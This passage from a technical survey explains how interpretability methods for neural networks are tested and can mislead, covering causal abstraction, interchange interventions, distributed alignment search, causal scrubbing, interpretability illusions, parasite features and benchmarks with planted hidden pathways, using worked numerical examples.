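Recovery measures how much a state matters but doesn't show what it represents. Causal abstraction tests the more specific claim that the network works like a particular simple algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes a + b first and then adds c.

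The researcher picks a location in the network that might hold a + b. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6. Replacing the algorithm's intermediate sum in the base run with the one from the source run gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the location does hold a + b, copying its state from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for a location that stands for c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

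A single agreement is weak evidence. In this example, each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them gives 12. An explanation of the same method from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base 1 + 3 + 5, which separates the possibilities:

| What the location carries | Base 1, 2, 3; source 4, 5, 6 | Base 1, 3, 5; source 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
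| a only | 9 | 12 |
| a and b | 12 | 14 |
| a and c | 12 | 13 |
| b and c | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such trials:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

If the network gives the predicted answer in 80 of 100 swaps, IIA is 80%. The significance of that score depends on the task. On a yes/no question, a swap often leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, so even a location that has no effect on the network's answer can pass. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for swaps that should change the answer.

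### Learning which directions to swap

In a real network, no single number in a state need correspond to a variable of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which directions to swap. If w is one such direction, scaled to length 1,

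new state = base state + (w · source state − w · base state)w

This replaces the part of the state that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If there are several directions at right angles to one another, the method adds one such term for each.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Its state has two numbers, and the network outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. When p is false and q is true, the state is (−0.34, 0.94). When both are true, it is (0.60, 1.28). If the first case is the base and the second is the source, swapping in the source's value for p should change the output to "true".

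Swapping only the first number gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". But the network encodes p along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which mixes the two numbers. Swapping along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which changes the output to "true". The algorithm was correct, and the first test failed only because it swapped the wrong part of the state.

DAS finds such directions by repeatedly swapping the two runs' internal states along its current directions, comparing the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjusting the directions to reduce the disagreement. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of directions.

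In one experiment, a small network saw two pairs of objects and answered yes if both pairs matched or neither did. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% at the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that DAS trained on. A search as flexible as DAS can sometimes produce agreement even when the explanation is wrong.

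Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that a location in the adder holds the sum of a and b, because a location that holds a and b as separate numbers passes all the same tests. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by searching within the learned directions for parts that represented the individual inputs. In the network that compared objects, they found no part that represented the first object (IIA was about 51%, roughly chance).

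In a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences, some directions seemed at first to encode whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". These directions could be split into one part for each word, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 97%. BERT was evidently storing the two words there rather than the relation between them.

### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests predictions about how the output should change after a swap. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes many swaps that should leave the output unchanged. The hypothesis has to specify which parts of the whole network matter and what information each of them carries. The researcher then replaces the state of every part that supposedly doesn't matter with its state from a random input, and the state of every part that supposedly does with its state from an input that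 matches the original on the information that part carries.

Suppose the hypothesis about the adder is that a location holds only a + b. When the input is 1, 2, 3, the researcher can replace the state there with the one from 0, 3, 8, because the first two numbers also add up to 3. The network should still answer 6. If performance over many such replacements falls well below normal, the hypothesis leaves out something the network uses.

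In its full form, the test draws separate replacements for each path through the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of the test's conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaced the unused parts with their averages.

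Yet false hypotheses can pass this test. In the adder example, a network that stores a and b separately also answers 6 after the replacement, so the test does not reject the claim that it has already added them. Errors can also cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a hypothesis may omit half the parts that help with a task and all the parts that hinder it, and still seem to account for the model's full performance. Comparing outputs case by case instead of on average would expose some of these errors, but not the one about the adder, because the output there never changes.

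### Scores that depend on the method of removal

Causal scrubbing is one way to test a circuit, the set of parts and connections that supposedly performs a task. A more common test removes everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the scores were highly sensitive to small changes in method, such as whether the researcher removes whole parts or single connections, which positions the removal covers, and what replaces the missing states. The seven earlier studies they compared all used different methods.

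They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the method of removal. If every replacement comes from a sentence with the same structure but different names, the replacements still supply the grammar, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the replacements are zeros, the circuit has to do everything. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says what the replacements contained.

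Later work also found that results can depend on the choice of replacement. The preprint *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used replacements from matched prompts to find circuits that complete Python documentation. With average values instead, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The choice did not change the result in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing certain heads made the model go back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or states from matched inputs.

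Researchers also disagree somewhat about which replacement to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts in most situations because they allow precise comparisons and keep the network closer to its normal states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses averages because circuits that scored well with matched prompts tended to be unsatisfying and less complete. Both positions seem reasonable for different purposes. Matched prompts are good for locating one difference between two sentences, but a circuit claimed to perform a whole task should still perform it under more than one kind of replacement.

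### When later layers compensate

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's chosen word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output should also harm any later layers that rely on it.

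This happened because later layers behaved differently. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Other layers that normally lowered the chosen word's score also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper as finding that this compensation offsets about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a part that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

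Corrupting a state can produce false negatives. If a researcher corrupts the state at "keys" and the model still prefers "are", another part of the network may have performed a function that the state normally performs.

Removing several parts together can reveal the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint from July 2026, tested ways of finding backup heads in GPT-2 Small, using the task with John and Mary. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value. The paper's own method, which ranks heads by their effect when other heads are also missing, scored 0.94 to 0.97.

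### Checking the results while the tests run

Recovery and IIA are averages over a sample of swaps, so they need confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. But people often check the results after 100 swaps, then after 500, and stop when the score looks good. Each check adds another chance that the interval will miss the true value. If a researcher calculates an ordinary interval at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of them misses is roughly 19%.

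Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a preprint from July 2026, replaces ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n swaps is

average ± √[ln(2/δₙ) / 2n], with δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

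The values of δₙ add up to 0.05, however long the experiment continues. After 2,000 swaps, the margin is 0.070. A comparable interval for a single look would have a margin of 0.030.

A second version is narrower because it takes account of how much the scores vary. For each possible true average m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. After each swap,

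new capital = old capital × [1 + bet × (score − m)]

The gambler has to choose the bet before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so any m for which the gambler reaches $20 can be ruled out. Suppose every swap scores 1, m is 0.5 and the bet is always 0.5. The gambler's capital grows by 25% with each swap and passes $20 after 14 swaps, which rules out a true average of 0.5.

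Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then make the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score:

weight = how often the intended test would choose this swap / how often the researcher chose it

If one kind of swap should make up 10% of the test but the researcher draws it 30% of the time, each result from it gets a weight of one third. A fixed share of swaps must still be drawn at the test's intended rates, so that no single result gets a very large weight. In Asiaee's experiments, this targeted sampling was no faster on average than random sampling. Even when the aim was to show that an explanation was poor, random sampling took a median of 88 swaps and the better of the two targeted methods took 118, although each figure comes from only five runs.

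Reporting the best of many locations requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of candidates, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small leaves about 0.03% each. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, an October 2026 preprint, instead randomly exchanges the labels within each pair of inputs, repeats the whole search, and measures how often a search on the scrambled data finds an effect as large as the real one.

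Asiaee tested circuits for the John and Mary task by restoring between 3 and 13 heads from the clean run. After 2,000 pairs, average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972, with a margin of about 0.005 for the gambling method. The three-head circuit scored 0.964, probably because its heads come late in the process and carry the results of earlier ones. Its score is therefore poor evidence that three heads perform the whole task.

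The result also depends on how many units are swapped. In a separate test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and checked whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. The best version matched the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers can use a confidence sequence to estimate either figure precisely, but it doesn't show which test to use or whether the swap worked by the route the explanation describes.

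## When an intervention gives the right answer by the wrong route

A swap between two runs can change the output exactly as an explanation predicts, even when the model never produces its answer that way on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network small enough to work through by hand.

The network takes in a number x and returns the same number. Its internal state has three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and

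output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input therefore affects the output only through h₃. The first number, h₁, also holds x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

Let the base be x = 1, with the state (1, 0, 1), and the source x = 3, with the state (3, 0, 3). These are the results of swapping along four directions:

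| Direction swapped | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ mixed equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, the source's value along the mixed direction is 3/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the swap adds (1, 1, 0) to the base state. All of the difference between the two runs comes from h₁, but moving the state along the mixed direction also raises h₂ from 0 to 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

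The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the mixed direction has an IIA of 100%, just like h₃. DAS selects a direction only by the resulting output, so it could return either one. If it returned the mixed direction, a researcher would conclude that the network carries x in two numbers, even though those numbers play no part in its answer.

### A dormant route in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary, where the model must finish the sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

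Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which expands the representation at one position into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then multiplies these by a matrix of output weights and adds the result back to the representation. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. This made it a good place to look for a false result.

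Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction in this MLP's neurons that carries the order of the names. The base and source sentences differed only in that order. They measured

fall in logit difference = 1 − patched difference / base difference

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name, and a larger fall means that it prefers the wrong one. They ran the same tests on a direction that DAS had found in the main representation after layer 8, to which the MLP adds its output:

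| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole main representation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the main representation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

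Swapping one direction in the MLP cut the logit difference by almost half, but swapping the entire MLP state, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, the larger swap should also have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

The third row helps explain the discrepancy. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on later layers. These dimensions form the null space of the output weights. When Makelov and colleagues removed the null-space part of the direction, most of the effect disappeared. The two sentences differed mainly along that part, as they did along h₁ in the small network, and the swap turned this difference into a change in the MLP's output along a direction where the output normally varies little.

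The direction in the main representation lost little of its effect in the corresponding test. It also resembled the direction to which the copying heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues think swaps in the main representation are generally less prone to this problem. Every earlier layer adds its output at that position to the same representation, so no signal can bypass the swap there, whereas the signal about the names can bypass the MLP.

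Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the researchers found single directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished when they removed the null-space part of the direction. They also showed that changing an MLP's state along a single direction can often approximate an edit made with ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output weights. This may explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the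 model stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the proposed test, which removes the null-space part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives, would also reject correct explanations.

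Their main example is the small network, where h₃ is plainly the right answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the direction of h₃ splits into a part that they read and a part that they ignore:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The ignored part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The source state minus the base state is (2, 0, 2), and its dot product with the remaining part is 0.4. Swapping along the remaining part therefore adds 0.4 × (0, 0.4, 0.2), which raises the output by only 0.4, from 1 to 1.4. The full swap raised it by 2, so the correct direction keeps 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion. The same calculation for the mixed direction gives an output of 1.8, or 40% of the effect, so the test ranks the wrong direction above the correct one.

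However, the result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they swap along it. In the small network, this turns both directions into (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both swaps then give an output of 3. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The rescaled test accepts the correct direction, but it also accepts the mixed one.

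This happens because the network outputs a single number, so its output weights can read only one direction. In GPT-2 they can read 768 dimensions, and the rescaled test did separate the two cases. The direction in the main representation kept about nine tenths of its effect, while the one in the MLP kept less than a third. The calculation by Wu and colleagues shows that the test isn't guaranteed to work in general, but it doesn't account for the GPT-2 result.

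They argue more broadly that ordinary inputs make a network's states vary in many directions, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space of whatever comes next. In the small network, for example, the states vary along (1, 0, 1) even though the output ignores h₁. A network can therefore use a direction that has a large null-space part. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but regard this as a fact about how networks represent things.

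They also suggest that the small network can be described in more than one way, much as x − x + x returns x by copying it twice. Makelov and colleagues accept a similar point. Rotating the axes of the three-number state puts the mixed direction in the place of h₃, so the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend partly on how one describes the network. But they reply that a similar rotation in a language model would have to combine an MLP's neurons with the main representation, which are separate parts of the model.

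Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they would treat an IIA that low as a failure to find anything. They had obtained an IIA of about 85% in an earlier study of a different model. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. For example, it halves if the right answer's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%.

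That example is far from what happened in GPT-2. The average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that ratio to about 6, a substantial loss of confidence. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal, and that three parts with effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

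Still, comparing IIA across locations would have kept a researcher from being misled in this case. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS throughout GPT-2, IIA was about 70% for the main representation after layer 8, 48% for the output of that layer's attention, 4% for the MLP's neurons, and about 0% for the MLP's output. The risk is greater for researchers who look at one location and report only the logit difference.

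Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This test can only support the algorithm "give the source's answer", which doesn't explain how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues would train on many pairs and test on others.

The two groups agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about what a successful swap is evidence for. The swap in the MLP is at least weak evidence that a certain direction can control the output. However, the swap of the whole MLP is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 uses that direction when it reads an ordinary sentence.

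### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) builds on a distinction that Satchel Grant and colleagues drew in 2025. Grant and colleagues showed that common interventions, including activation patching and DAS, routinely put the model in states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They call this divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour by a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

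The small network illustrates both harmless and pernicious divergence. All its natural states have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping h₁ alone gives (3, 0, 1), which no input can produce, but the output stays at 1, so the divergence is harmless. Swapping the mixed direction gives (2, 1, 1) and activates h₂. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. This one is pernicious for a claim about how the network normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output.

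In the small network, the more dangerous swap leaves the state closer to its natural range. It produces (2, 1, 1), which gives the right answer by the wrong route and is 1.22 away from the nearest natural state. The correct swap of h₃ produces (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 away. Grant and colleagues proposed a way to reduce divergence during training, but it reduces both kinds, and they left open how to tell the two apart.

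### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, describes a wrong route that requires only two directions and no dormant part of the model. One direction separates inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. The model does not connect them, but an alignment map, the function that specifies which part of a state represents a variable, can combine them into what looks like a single feature.

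Sutter and colleagues give an example using grammatical gender. English verbs don't agree with gender, so a competent model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose someone claims that the model picks "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. The example adds one neuron to a copy of the model, with a value of −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron isn't connected to anything later in the model, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

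In a hypothetical model, the relevant part of the state is (gender, number), and the model answers "is" when the second value is negative and "are" when it is positive. "Man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "woman" gives (1, −0.5). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, a swap along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) to the base. The new state is (0, 0.5), so the model answers "are" and gender appears to control the verb.

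DAS normally uses rotations, which limit this effect. With the two directions at right angles, a swap along one mixed direction can move the number value by at most half the difference in gender. If "man" gave (−1, −3) and "woman" (1, −3), no such swap would reach a positive number value. A more general linear map removes the limit because it can read along one direction and write along another:

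new state = base state + [read · (source state − base state)] × write

If the read direction is (1, 0) and the write direction is (1, 2), the new state is (−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 1), and the model again answers "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart. Let k be how far the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. A swap between groups has to carry every state across the boundary where the output changes, while a swap within one group must not carry any state across. Both conditions hold if

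(m + s) / 2d < k < g / r

Here m is the furthest that any natural state lies along the steering direction, and s is how far along it a state must be for the output to be settled. Each group lies at least d from the line dividing the two, and r is the largest difference between states in the same group. The smallest distance between a natural state and the steering threshold is g. In the example, m is 3, d is 1 and s is close to 0, so k has to be above about 1.5, and it was 2. In this case k has no upper limit because the states within each group are identical.

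Nothing in these conditions requires the model to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

### The experiments on agreement and addition

They then looked for such features in real models. For the false agreement rule, they used Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary agreement in both number and gender. Their map rotates the state, then applies a general linear map to two of its coordinates and swaps one of them. On new sentences, swaps between masculine and feminine subjects strongly changed the relative probability of singular and plural verbs, even though all the subjects were singular. Rotations alone also had some effect, but a less consistent one.

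No one would propose that rule, so the false feature is harmless by itself. The second experiment concerns an explanation that researchers had proposed for how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. They hypothesized that the model represents whether the ones digits produce a carry. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the swap replaces only the carry, the model should answer 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find such a feature, but the more flexible map found one in layer 20.

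Three further checks suggest that this feature is spurious:

- Sutter and colleagues trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Every one succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A carry that changes the answer by 3 has no place in any sensible method of addition.
- They removed the two-dimensional part of the state that the original map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. Later layers might have compensated for the loss, as they note, but the result gives little sign that addition depends on this part.
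- They plotted where ordinary inputs lie in the two-dimensional space and what the model answers when an intervention moves a state to each point.

The plot provides an "orthogonality diagnostic". For genuine number agreement, singular subjects lie in the region where the model favours singular verbs, and plural subjects lie in the region where it favours plural verbs, so the direction that separates the inputs can also change the output. For both spurious features, the two groups of inputs lie side by side in a region where the output doesn't change. The output changes along the diagonal perpendicular to the one that separates the groups.

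The diagnostic is easy to read in two dimensions, but a larger map would require another way to compare the directions. Right angles are only one sign that two directions are unrelated, and parasite features can exist without them. Sutter and colleagues don't completely define what it means for directions to "operate independently" in a network. In the gender example, knowledge of English is enough to tell whether they do. In the addition example, both directions concern arithmetic, so the case depends more on the ability to add 3 as easily as 10. That ability doesn't show that Llama has no carry feature, because Llama may represent one nonlinearly.

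Parasite features include the cases that Makelov and colleagues described, but the test for those cases can miss others. The separating direction doesn't have to lie in a null space. For example, it may encode a subject's gender, which a model may use to choose between "he" and "she". The altered state may also look natural. In the worked example, (1, 1) represents a feminine subject with a positive number value, much as "The women next to the counter" might.

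In another test, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A swap could make the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On new sentences, the swap made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label, on average. This suggests that suitable pairs of directions are easy to find. However, Sutter and colleagues looked for them deliberately and did not estimate how often an ordinary study would report one.

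### Planting a hidden pathway

In a normal model, nobody knows which successful swaps used the wrong route, so it is hard to judge any method for detecting them. Liu and Chen deal with this by building hidden pathways into four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

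Each planted unit computes

activity = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer's MLP at the final position and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. A swap that pushes u · x above b turns the unit on, and the unit then changes the output.

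The pathway has four versions. In the first three, it consists of new units, drives one existing neuron, or spreads over 64 existing neurons. At least some neurons then leave their usual range, so anyone who examines neurons one by one can see the pathway. In the fourth, the pathway is spread over 128 neurons, and Liu and Chen keep each of them within its usual range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

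For each swap that produced the expected answer, the model was run again with the planted pathway switched off. If the answer changed, the swap had depended on the wrong mechanism. The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions in total, including those on models without planted pathways.

They then tested whether various scores could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. One was the distance between the altered state and its nearest natural neighbour. Another, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens later in the network:

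1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position, separately for each answer.
2. Make the swap and note the answer.
3. Repeat the swap, but clamp those neurons, layer by layer, to the ranges recorded for that answer.
4. Divide the loss of margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts:

score = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin

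Suppose the typical logit difference between the two answers has a size of 4. After a swap, the logit for "is" is 3 higher than the logit for "are", but with clamping it is 2 lower. Clamping lowers the difference by 5, so the score is 5/4, or 1.25. A negative result counts as zero. A swap that changes only directions that don't affect later layers also scores zero, however far it moves the state.

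A further version first replaces the activity in each later layer with the closest pattern that fits similar natural runs, and then clamps it. This is meant to catch unusual combinations. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, with the range across the four models:

| Task and pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Natural pattern, then clamping |
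|---|---|---|---|
| he/she, visible | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| he/she, within range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| is/are, visible | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| is/are, within range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance from natural states was worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes in every model. As in the small network, these successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. The result may partly reflect their design, since they set the thresholds just above the natural range. Real hidden pathways, if they exist, could be harder to activate.

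Clamping did well on the visible pathways, partly because of how the test was built. Clamping newly added units to their natural range turns them off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to decide which successes were genuine. They describe these results as a sanity check. The pathways that stay within the natural range are the harder test, and on those clamping fell to 0.39 for Qwen on the pronoun task. The version that restores a natural pattern did much better on both Pythia models but reached only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2 on that task.

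Individual scores can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21, so they rely on averages over many settings.

The benchmark also measured how often DAS uses a hidden pathway when one is available. When trained on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, DAS got more than half of its margin from the pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the agreement task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

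Liu and Chen tried penalizing DAS during training on GPT-2 whenever later activity looked unnatural. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS still found some successes, but nearly all used the planted pathway.

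### How common the problem is

Makelov and colleagues expect nearly every MLP between two parts of a model that exchange a signal to contain a misleading direction. Wu and colleagues largely accept this claim, but it doesn't establish how often such directions lead researchers to a false result. Liu and Chen provide some evidence on this from models without planted pathways.

They counted how many successful swaps had a clamping score above 1, meaning that unusual later activity supplied more than a typical margin. With ordinary patching, DAS and two related methods, at most 0.8% of successful swaps scored that high on any task in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. The tests included sentences like the one about Mary and John for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

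They also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the directions along which the states vary most. Any success must then come from other directions, which makes this a good way to look for hidden routes. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of the main directions of variation excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the few excluded directions.

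Qwen was the exception, with about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the agreement task scoring above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). All of these cases came from swaps at the final position, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 in 808 successes. Restricted DAS also succeeded in only 6% of its attempts on this task. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off, and because clamping may exaggerate the loss if later layers react to it. The 30% is a reason to distrust successes that appear only after the obvious directions have been excluded from the search, but it doesn't suggest that 30% of ordinary findings about Qwen are wrong.

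The low figures for standard methods are reassuring only about pathways that clamping can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways, but at most 2.6% for pathways within range. The method also examines only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss a route through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer.

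Clamping would probably miss parasite features as well. It compares later activity with ordinary runs that gave the same answer. If a swap changes "The man" so that the later layers process it like an ordinary plural subject, their activity will be normal for the answer "are", and clamping will change little. The alignment map made the false link between gender and number before those layers ran. The addition experiment offers a better way to detect this, because it used the same search to look for rules that the model could not plausibly be following.

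## When the search method can make almost any explanation fit

The search that found a carry feature in Llama worked just as well for absurd rules of addition, so its success is little evidence for the carry feature or for any of those rules. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which came before the paper on parasite features, proves that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, it can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task.

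### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own number, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
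- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore computer rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same state. The third assumption can fail in language models because the output stage may be unable to rank some words first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

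### How the map does the work

The earlier example of a network that adds three numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes a − 7c and then adds b + 8c. This is an absurd way to add, but it always gives a + b + c. The intermediate value is −20 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and −38 for the source input 4, 5, 6. Copying the source's value into the base should give −38 + 2 + 24 = −12.

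The map makes the network give this answer in two steps:

1. It recodes every state that ordinary inputs produce, so that each number in the new code is enough to identify the whole input. One of these numbers gets the label "a − 7c". The label is accurate in the sense that anyone who knows the input can work out a − 7c, along with everything else about the input.
2. A swap combines the labelled number from 4, 5, 6 with the other numbers from 1, 2, 3. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can decode it into any state that isn't already taken. It picks one that makes the network answer −12.

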